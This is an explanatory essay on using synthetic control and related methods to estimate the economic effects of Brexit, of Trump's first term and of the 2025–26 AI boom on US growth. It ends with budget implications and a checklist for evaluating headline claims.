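The best-known macroeconomic use of synthetic control concerns Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016. The vote suited the method because it had a clear date and surprised most people. Betting markets had put the chance of a Leave victory at about 30%.

Born, Müller and colleagues (2017) estimated that the Brexit vote had already lowered British GDP by 1.3% by the third quarter of 2017. Their published article, *The costs of economic nationalism*, put the loss at 1.7% to 2.5% by the end of 2018. Mendez, in *From DiD to SDID*, later applied several newer versions of the method to the same data, and each gave a larger loss. Estimates kept growing as more years passed, and John Springford of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, estimated a loss of 5.5% by mid-2022.

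Critics mostly object to the choice of donors. Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) notes that Britain shows no loss when compared with France and Germany, or with the G7 average, because those countries also grew slowly after 2016. Later estimates are also complicated by the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock, which hit countries differently, so a gap measured in 2025 includes those differences as well as the effect of Brexit.

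Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, tried to deal with both objections. They compared Britain with 33 countries using five kinds of weights, including a synthetic control, trade shares and a simple average. Depending on the weights, Britain's GDP per person had grown 6% to 10% less than that of the comparison countries by early 2025, with an average shortfall of 8%. Weights that favoured large, nearby economies gave the smallest shortfall, and the synthetic control was among the methods that gave the largest.

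Then they estimated the loss a second way, with a survey of about 7,000 British firms. They scored how dependent each firm had been on the EU before the vote, using its exports, imports, migrant staff, regulation, directors and ownership. After the vote, investment growth at a firm with average dependence was 1.7 points a year lower than it would have been with none, and employment growth was about 0.5 points lower. Adding up these effects and those on productivity gave a GDP loss of 6%. Controlling for how badly the pandemic had hit each firm barely changed the results, because the firms it hurt most were generally not the ones most dependent on the EU.

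The difference between the two figures is expected, because the firm comparison misses anything that affected all firms alike, such as weaker consumer confidence, while the country comparison includes everything that happened to Britain, whether or not Brexit caused it. Their rough agreement makes a substantial loss much more credible than either result would alone. But the firm estimate assumes that the firms most dependent on the EU, which had been growing faster than others before 2016, would have kept their lead in growth. If that lead would have shrunk anyway, for example because world trade slowed, 6% is too high.

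The economist Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, thinks the 8% figure is almost entirely wrong. Britain's economy has grown by about 12% since 2016, faster than those of Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Another 8% would have put it far ahead of its European peers, which Jessop finds unlikely. He calls the synthetic Britain an odd mixture because the United States made up 61.4% of it and the rest was Estonia, Greece, Italy, Ireland, Latvia, Iceland and Hungary, with no Germany or France.

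The American share matters because the US economy has had its own advantages since 2016, including cheap energy, large government deficits and the AI boom. If these made it 3% larger than it would otherwise have been, the synthetic Britain would be about 1.8% too large (0.614 × 3), and a measured loss of 10% would really be about 8%. AI alone could have caused only a much smaller error by early 2025. In a BBC report carried by Hiru News, Bloom replied that Britain had been growing quickly before the vote and could have kept up with the United States at least partly.

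Germany and France are also imperfect comparisons. They trade heavily with Britain, so Brexit may have hurt them too, which would make Britain's loss look smaller. A revised version by Bloom and colleagues keeps the GDP loss at 6% to 8% but cuts the top of the range for lost investment from 18% to 13%. The synthetic control had also differed most from the other comparisons on investment, with a loss of 26% against about 15% for the rest.

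Ten years after the referendum, few economists dispute that Brexit reduced British GDP, but they still disagree about how much. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, puts the loss at 4%, according to Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025). Alabrese and colleagues estimate 3% to 5% from quarterly GDP and 7% to 8% from annual output data. The estimates differ by a factor of about two, even though Brexit has a known date, a single treated country and a decade of data.

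### The United States after the 2016 election

President Trump claimed credit for the strong US economy of 2017 to 2019. Born, Müller and colleagues, who had made the first Brexit estimates, applied the same method to the United States. *Stable genius*, published on VoxEU in July 2018, describes their first comparison, which used 30 other rich countries. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Trump* (2019, revised 2021) is their fuller study.

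The synthetic United States drew on 24 donor countries and matched US GDP, employment and the labour force in every quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2016. The quarterly unemployment rate was left out of the match as a check, and the synthetic United States reproduced its path fairly well. Consumption and trade matched less closely. Consumption was 69% of GDP in the real United States but 58% in the synthetic one, and the real country had a trade deficit of 4.3% of GDP while the synthetic one had a surplus of 1.5%.

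The weights changed a good deal with small changes in method. The table shows how they changed when the researchers moved the start of the Trump period from the election to the inauguration, one quarter later, and when they matched GDP without the job figures.

| Donor | Main version | Start at inauguration | GDP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Portugal | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
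| Canada | 0.15 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| Japan | 0.10 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| South Korea | 0.10 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Ireland | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| New Zealand | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Slovakia | 0.05 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
| Australia | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.16 |

In all three versions, US GDP lagged slightly behind the synthetic control after the election, caught up, and was almost level with it when the pandemic began. Employment and unemployment also stayed close to their synthetic paths until the end of 2019. Born and colleagues concluded that there was no "Trump effect" on growth, positive or negative.

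The real United States did not pull ahead of the synthetic one, and this result is more convincing because the likely errors would have made the real one look better. Britain was the largest donor, and the same researchers had found that the Brexit vote had reduced its GDP by roughly 2% by the end of 2018. That would make the synthetic United States about 0.5% too small in the main version and 1.4% too small in the GDP-only version. American tariffs may also have hurt the donors, which would bias the comparison in the same direction.

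The method estimates only the total effect of the policies, so a total near zero is consistent with several sizeable effects that cancel out. For example, the 2017 tax law may have raised output while tariffs and higher interest rates reduced it. The method also cannot reliably detect a total effect smaller than the usual drift between the two series.

The study is a useful warning for 2026, because supporters of the administration can again point to fast American growth. The US economy grew by about 3.2% from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2026, more than any other in the G7, according to BBC Verify figures in Main Street Independent's *US GDP grew 3.2% since end of 2024* (2026). But the United States usually grows faster than most of the G7. It did so from 2017 to 2019, when the synthetic United States grew just as fast.

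### Applying the method to AI

Building a synthetic United States for 2026 and crediting AI with any gap between it and the actual United States would fail for several reasons that more donors or better data would not fix.

AI has no clear starting date. If the analyst dates it from the release of ChatGPT, the matching period includes the pandemic. Britain and other countries paid employers to keep staff on, while the United States let unemployment rise and paid larger benefits. American firms therefore came out of the pandemic with a different number of surplus workers from firms in those countries, and productivity would have followed different paths afterwards even without AI.

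Starting in the summer of 2026 avoids that problem, but by then AI had been affecting the American economy for several years, so the matching period already contains some of its effect. If AI was adding half a point a year to US growth, the calculation would give more weight to faster-growing donors to match it. The gap would then show only what AI added beyond that half point.

Abadie and colleagues could leave out states that had introduced their own tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes sharply, but every rich country that could serve as a donor is adopting AI. The gap therefore measures AI's effect in the United States minus its effect in the donor countries. If AI adds 1 percentage point to American growth and 0.6 points to growth in the donor countries, the gap is 0.4 points. The part of AI's effect that all the countries share drops out, as the missing intercept does in industry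 comparisons.

Britain's GDP, for example, grew by 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of demand linked to AI, according to Euronews' *UK economy grows 0.7% in third quarter as AI demand lifts output* (2026). That is an annual rate of 2.8%, 1.5 points below the American rate of 4.3%. If AI demand accounted for 0.2 points of that 0.7%, Britain would have grown at an annual rate of about 2% without it, and the gap would be 2.3 points rather than 1.5.

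The American boom also affects the donor countries directly. South Korea, which had a weight of 0.10 in the main 2016 comparison, sells memory chips for US data centres. If chip exports raised Korean growth by 2 percentage points, the synthetic United States would grow 0.2 points faster and AI's effect would look smaller. But if European savings flow into American data centres instead of European factories, European growth falls and AI's effect in the United States looks larger. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD counts AI investment and the trade in AI equipment among the things raising growth worldwide, so on balance the gap between the United States and its synthetic control probably understates what the boom adds to American demand.

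Other shocks do not hit all countries equally. The United States became a net energy exporter in 2019, while Japan and most of Europe import much of their fuel, so the war with Iran should have hurt them more. American policy also changed during the same months, with tax cuts, tariffs, immigration restrictions and deregulation. The invented figures below, in percentage points of annual growth, show how these effects could combine.

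| Cause | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| AI in the United States | +0.8 |
| AI in the donor countries, including chip exports | −0.5 |
| US tax cuts | +0.2 |
| US tariffs | −0.3 |
| Energy shock hitting donors harder | +0.4 |
| Measured gap | +0.6 |

The gap between US growth and the synthetic control's growth reflects everything specific to the United States, and AI is only part of that. If AI had added nothing to growth anywhere, the gap would still be 0.3 points.

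Dropping the affected donors has a drawback, because it raises the smallest possible p-value. An analyst who starts with 24 donors and removes the chip exporters, the countries hit hardest by the energy shock and those most affected by US tariffs might have 14 left. The minimum would then be 1/15, or 0.067, so no gap could be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The G7 figures for the second quarter of 2026 show how much the result depends on the remaining donors. The OECD's first estimates put quarterly growth at 0.8% in Canada, 0.4% in Britain and the United States, 0.3% in Japan, and 0.2% in Germany, France and Italy, according to 金融界's *经合组织公布初步数据，七国集团二季度增速放缓至0.3%* (2026). One quarter is far too little data for a real synthetic control, but it is enough to compare different weights.

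| Comparison group | Its growth, % | US growth minus the group's, points |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy, equally weighted | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| All six other members, equally weighted | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Britain, Canada and Japan, in the proportions of the 2016 study | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The United States was ahead, level or behind, depending on the comparison. Revisions add to the uncertainty and now put US growth for that quarter at about 0.55%.

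### What other countries and states can still show

Comparing countries is a good way to test for shared causes. If a worldwide recovery had produced the American acceleration in the summer of 2026, growth in other rich countries should have sped up too. Instead, growth across the OECD slowed from 0.7% in the second quarter to 0.6% in the third, Kommersant reports.

The OECD total includes the United States, which produces roughly two fifths of the group's output. US growth rose from about 0.55% in the second quarter to 0.84% in the third, in the data available when the OECD published its figures, so growth in the other members must have slowed by more than the total did. Excluding the United States, growth was about 0.8% in the second quarter ((0.7 − 0.4 × 0.55) ÷ 0.6) and 0.4% in the third. Rounding in the published totals could change each of these estimates by almost 0.1 points, but not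 enough to turn the slowdown into an acceleration. Of the 27 countries with third-quarter data, 21 grew, four were flat and two shrank, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PIB da OCDE cresce 0,6% no 3º trimestre* (2026).

A shared recovery is therefore a poor explanation for the American acceleration. The cause must be either specific to the United States or something that affected it differently from other countries, such as higher energy prices or a worldwide AI boom centred there.

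Analysts can compare US states, which share a central bank and federal laws and had similar pandemic policies. To study data-centre construction, they could compare Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centres, with a weighted average of states that have built few. They should leave out neighbouring states that supply Virginia with electricians or power. With 40 comparison states, the smallest possible p-value from a placebo test is 1/41, or about 0.024.

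The test would be stronger if several states had building booms. If three out of 43 states had one, the analyst could rank their average gap among those of all 12,341 possible groups of three, so the number of donors would no longer limit the p-value in practice. The result would still be a local effect, which leaves out the higher interest rates that a national boom causes in every state.

Comparing states can also test the effects of policy. Kansas cut its income taxes sharply in 2012 while its neighbours did not, and Eli Ben-Michael, Avi Feller and Jesse Rothstein used a refined synthetic control to show that the cuts did not raise its output. The 2025 tax law applies nationwide, but only some states let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately for state taxes, as they now can for federal taxes. Comparing those states with the rest would test how the immediate deduction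 affects investment, but the difference in tax is small. At a state tax rate of 7%, deducting a $100 million purchase immediately instead of over five years saves a company only about $1 million, a third of the federal saving.

Sectors are harder to match. Output per worker in the information sector has long grown several times as fast as in the whole economy, so no weighted average of slower-growing industries that use little AI, such as construction and restaurants, can reproduce that growth. The information sector would appear to pull ahead of its synthetic control from any starting date, including dates long before generative AI existed.

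## Combining the estimates into one answer

An analyst cannot simply add up the results of these methods, because they are in different units and some of them measure the same effect. Converting them to one unit makes it possible to estimate a range for AI's contribution to the acceleration.

### One unit and one period

The conversion is easiest for a narrow question. BLS estimates that productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, 0.6 points above the 2007 to 2019 pace. The November GDP revision could raise the figure to about 2.4%, so there are 0.6 to 0.9 points to explain.

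Some estimates measure an effect on the level of GDP rather than on its growth. In Furman's simulation, the AI buildout and higher share prices raise GDP by 0.6%. If that effect built up over two years, it added 0.3 points a year to GDP growth but less than 0.1 points to productivity growth, because hours usually rise about three quarters as much as output when demand increases. When extra productive capacity raises output, the full gain counts toward productivity growth because it requires no extra hours.

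Each estimate also needs to be labeled as demand, capacity or a total. The gap between the United States and a synthetic control is a total, so it already includes the effects of AI, tax cuts and tariffs. Adding a separate AI estimate to it would count AI twice.

The table converts earlier estimates into points of productivity growth over the year. The ranges are rough, and several rest on judgement.

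| Cause | Basis | Kind | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI equipment | Growth accounting | Capacity | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Use of AI at work | Surveys of time saved | Capacity | 0 to 0.4 |
| AI spending and share prices | Furman's simulation | Demand | 0 to 0.1 |
| 2025 tax law | Past tax changes | Mostly demand | 0 to 0.1 |
| Interest-rate cuts | Past rate changes | Demand | 0 to 0.1 |
| Tariffs | Past tariffs, industry comparisons | Costs | −0.1 to 0.1 |
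| Deregulation | Past estimates | Capacity | 0 to 0.1 |

The two AI capacity rows overlap, so a fair range for both together is 0.1 to 0.5 points. AI's effect on capacity would then explain between a ninth and five sixths of the gap.

The low ends of the estimates sum to zero and the high ends to 1.0 point, but errors in separate estimates rarely all go the same way. If the errors are independent, the likely range for the total is about 0.25 to 0.75 points, with a midpoint of 0.5. The midpoint leaves 0.1 points unexplained if the gap is 0.6, and 0.4 if it is 0.9.

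The answer should include the unexplained remainder. Scaling up the estimates for each cause to fill a 0.9-point gap would raise AI's midpoint from 0.3 to 0.54 points without any new evidence. The remainder includes the end of labour hoarding, the effect of immigration enforcement on the mix of workers, and chance. Chance alone could be larger than anything in the table, because if quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, a four-quarter average has a standard error of 1.5 points.

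Over the whole period since late 2022, the policy rows fall almost to zero because the tax law dates only from July 2025. AI's contribution is also smaller because few firms used it in the first two years, so more of the longer pickup remains unexplained.

Exposure designs have no row because they measure the same AI gains in another way, and only as a difference between industries, but they are still a useful check. Çakır Melek and Miller found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity pickup, and that AI adoption explains little of it. An AI effect near 0.5 points a year since 2022 would be hard to reconcile with that finding, but an effect that only recently reached 0.3 points would not be.

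### When two causes work together

The table lists a separate effect for each cause, but expensing makes data centres cheaper, so AI and the tax law together can add more to growth than the sum of their separate effects. If AI alone would add 0.4 points, expensing alone would add 0.2, and the two together add 0.8, then 0.2 points of the increase occur only because both are present.

AI's part then depends on the order in which the analyst introduces the causes. If AI comes first, it gets 0.4 points and expensing gets the other 0.4. If expensing comes first, it gets 0.2 and AI gets 0.6. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all possible orders as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. This average, called the Shapley value, gives AI 0.5 points and expensing 0.3, which add up to 0.8.

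Most policy questions call for one of the other figures.

| Question | Answer, points |
|---|---|
| How much growth would be lost if Congress repealed expensing during the AI boom? | 0.4 |
| How much would be lost if the AI boom ended and expensing stayed? | 0.6 |
| How much would AI add in a similar country without expensing? | 0.4 |
| How much would expensing have added without AI? | 0.2 |
| How should a report divide all 0.8 points? | 0.5 to AI, 0.3 to expensing |

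Adding the first two answers gives 1.0 points, more than the growth there is to share.

The methods also tend to estimate different quantities. Romer and Romer's multipliers come from tax changes before the AI boom, so estimates based on them are closer to the 0.2 points that expensing alone adds. Growth accounting attributes every server to AI, including those that companies bought because of the tax break, so its estimate is closer to 0.6 points.

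One weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on how the analyst lists the causes. If the analyst splits AI into chips and models, each useless without the other, there are six orders instead of two, and expensing's average contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.27 points although nothing about the economy has changed. The method also needs an estimate of growth under every combination of causes. The ten causes listed earlier have 1,024 combinations, so in practice an analyst has to group them.

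CBO expects both the tax law's effect on investment and the adoption of generative AI to support growth in 2027 and 2028. Adding separate estimates of the two effects would miss any growth that depends on both.

### How far each piece of evidence should move the answer

Evidence favours a cause only if it is more likely when that cause is at work than when it is not. Flat hours, for example, fit both AI and the end of labour hoarding. The rule for updating is:

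odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if AI is the cause ÷ probability if it is not)

The San Francisco Fed estimates that utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. We can use this to compare two possibilities, that AI adds 0.5 points a year to TFP growth and that it adds nothing. Adjusted TFP grew by about 0.5% a year from 2005 to 2022, so we would expect growth of 1.0% with AI and 0.5% without. We assume that annual growth varies around these figures with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

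The actual figure is 0.95 standard deviations below the value expected with AI and 0.61 below the value expected without it. On a bell curve, the relative likelihood of a result *z* standard deviations from the centre is e^(−z²/2), which gives 0.64 with AI and 0.83 without, a ratio of 0.77. An analyst who started with even odds would therefore lower the probability that AI adds 0.5 points from 50% to about 44%.

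A fall in TFP is only weak evidence against the AI explanation, because the data are so noisy. Luck's null result for industries has a likelihood ratio even closer to 1 if AI's effect is modest, because industry data would usually miss such an effect.

Multiplying ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Several sceptical arguments from 2026 use the same adjusted TFP series, in different vintages and over overlapping years, so they are not independent. An analyst who counted the 0.77 ratio three times would get 31% instead of 44%.

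The probabilities are also easy to adjust after the fact, since almost any outcome can seem to fit a favoured cause. Writing them down beforehand prevents this. For example, before BLS publishes detailed industry data for 2025, an analyst might predict that productivity growth will speed up by at least one percentage point more in AI-exposed industries than elsewhere. Suppose the analyst gives this a 60% chance if AI matters and a 30% chance if it does not. Starting from even odds, the analyst would have to raise the probability that AI matters to 67% if the prediction succeeded and lower it to 36% if it failed.

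CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) put roughly a two-thirds chance on GDP growth between 0.5% and 3.9% from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. With the 2.9% nowcast for the final quarter, growth for the year would be about 3.4% even if the first quarter had matched the third. The strong summer therefore leaves 2026 growth within the range that CBO considered likely when it assumed only a small effect from AI.

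### Why the verdicts of 2026 differ

The best-known estimates of AI's effect range from less than zero to 1.3 points, mainly because they count different things.

Furman told Yicai in July that AI had added half a point to growth in total since late 2019, an average of 0.07 points a year. Most of that probably came after ChatGPT's release, however. If half of it came in the latest year, AI added 0.25 points to growth that year, near the middle of the range of 0.1 to 0.5.

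Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, gave the same outlet a much more pessimistic estimate. He calculates that TFP did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that TFP growth turned negative in 2026. The 2026 result fits the San Francisco Fed's adjusted series. But unadjusted TFP rose by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter, and BLS attributes half of 2024's productivity growth to TFP.

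Even if Mihov is right about TFP, he has not shown that AI's contribution was negative, because TFP has many other causes and the gains from AI equipment count as capital deepening rather than TFP.

CBO's 0.1 points a year is a forecast for 2026 to 2036 (AEI), and CSIS describes it as the agency's first such adjustment. That gain would make output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI (Bove, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, 2026). CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, said in October that the agency had since detected an increase in TFP. CBO will publish its new view of AI early next year (Ma, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, 2026), and Swagel expects the new forecast to show stronger growth.

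The much larger figures measure spending. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. Equipment and software added a similar 1.2 points in the third quarter, before imports are subtracted.

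The White House Council of Economic Advisers also estimated 1.3 for 2025. Bove reports this as "1.3% of GDP growth", which taken literally is less than 0.03 percentage points. The council presumably meant 1.3 percentage points, since it compared AI investment with the building of the railways. Carpinelli and colleagues found about 0.4 points for the first nine months of 2025 after subtracting imports.

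| Verdict | Points a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | 0.07 on average since 2019 | Capacity |
| Mihov | Below 0 in 2026 | TFP from all causes |
| CBO | 0.1 from 2026 to 2036 | Capacity, forecast |
| Slok | 1.3 recently | Spending |
| White House economists | 1.3 in 2025 | Spending |

Slok and Furman can therefore both be right, but the capacity figures matter more for interest rates and the budget.

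### What a mistake would cost

CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* estimated in its 2024 edition that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower each year would add $304 billion to deficits from 2025 to 2034. The annual increase in the deficit grows over time, reaching $71 billion in 2034, because each year's shortfall in income adds to the last. Productivity growth faster by the same amount would reduce deficits by about as much. The 2026 edition estimates that its four scenarios would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036. Slower productivity growth was one of the scenarios in the 2024 edition.

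If AI adds nothing, rather than the 0.1 points a year CBO assumes, deficits over the decade would be about $300 billion larger than CBO projects. If AI adds 0.4 points a year for the whole decade, they would be about $900 billion smaller.

The effect on the budget also depends on whether growth comes from extra hours or extra productivity. In the 2024 edition, a labour force growing 0.1 points more slowly would add $142 billion to deficits, less than half as much as an equal slowdown in productivity growth. Mistaking extra hours for extra productivity would therefore more than double the expected benefit to the budget.

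Luck, writing for CSIS, warns of a forecasting error of up to $2.2 trillion if the productivity pickup proves temporary, or $1.1 trillion if half of the slowdown in hours reverses. Under CBO's rule, $2.2 trillion corresponds to about 0.7 points of productivity growth a year. But CBO expects GDP to grow 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 and the population 0.3%, so output per person would grow about 1.5% a year. Its baseline therefore does not seem to assume that most of the pickup will last, so the larger figure probably overstates the risk.

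The administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, 1.2 points more than CBO. If higher productivity accounted for the whole difference, and CBO's rule held for so large a change, deficits would be about $3.6 trillion smaller over ten years. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said 3% growth is enough for the country to outgrow its debt problem. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that holding debt steady as a share of GDP would take growth of 3.5% to 4%, and Swagel offered a rough figure of 5% to 6%, according to Ma. Even if AI explained the whole 0.9-point pickup since 2022, and all of it came on top of CBO's forecast, growth would be only 2.7%.

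AI-driven growth may also help the budget less than other growth. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale shows an AI boom moving income from workers to owners of capital, while the United States taxes wages at relatively high rates. Faster growth can raise interest rates as well. CBO estimated that rates 0.1 points higher would add $324 billion to deficits over the same ten years, enough to cancel the gain from 0.1 points of productivity growth.

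### A checklist for headline claims

1. Find out which growth rate the claim explains, and over which period.
2. Convert the claim to percentage points. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) appeared in August. If the headline referred to the second quarter, a third of the 1.5% growth that BEA was reporting in early September is 0.5 points. The same 0.5 points is less than a quarter of the revised 2.2%.
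3. Read past the headline for hedges. PYMNTS's own summary was that AI developments "could be driving" about a third of growth.
4. Decide whether the figure measures spending or productive capacity. If it would be the same with every new data centre standing empty, it measures spending.
5. Check whether the analyst subtracted imports, and whether inventories and software that has nothing to do with AI are in the count.
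6. For an acceleration, ask whether the cause itself sped up.
7. Look for the counterfactual. The latest forecast from before the event is usually better than last quarter's growth or an old trend.
8. If the evidence compares industries or firms, ask how the analyst got from there to a national figure, and what happens to the result without the most influential industry.
9. Add up the credit that everyone is claiming. If it exceeds the acceleration, some of it is probably joint, or another cause is reducing growth.
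10. Ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, and whether the person making the claim predicted it beforehand.
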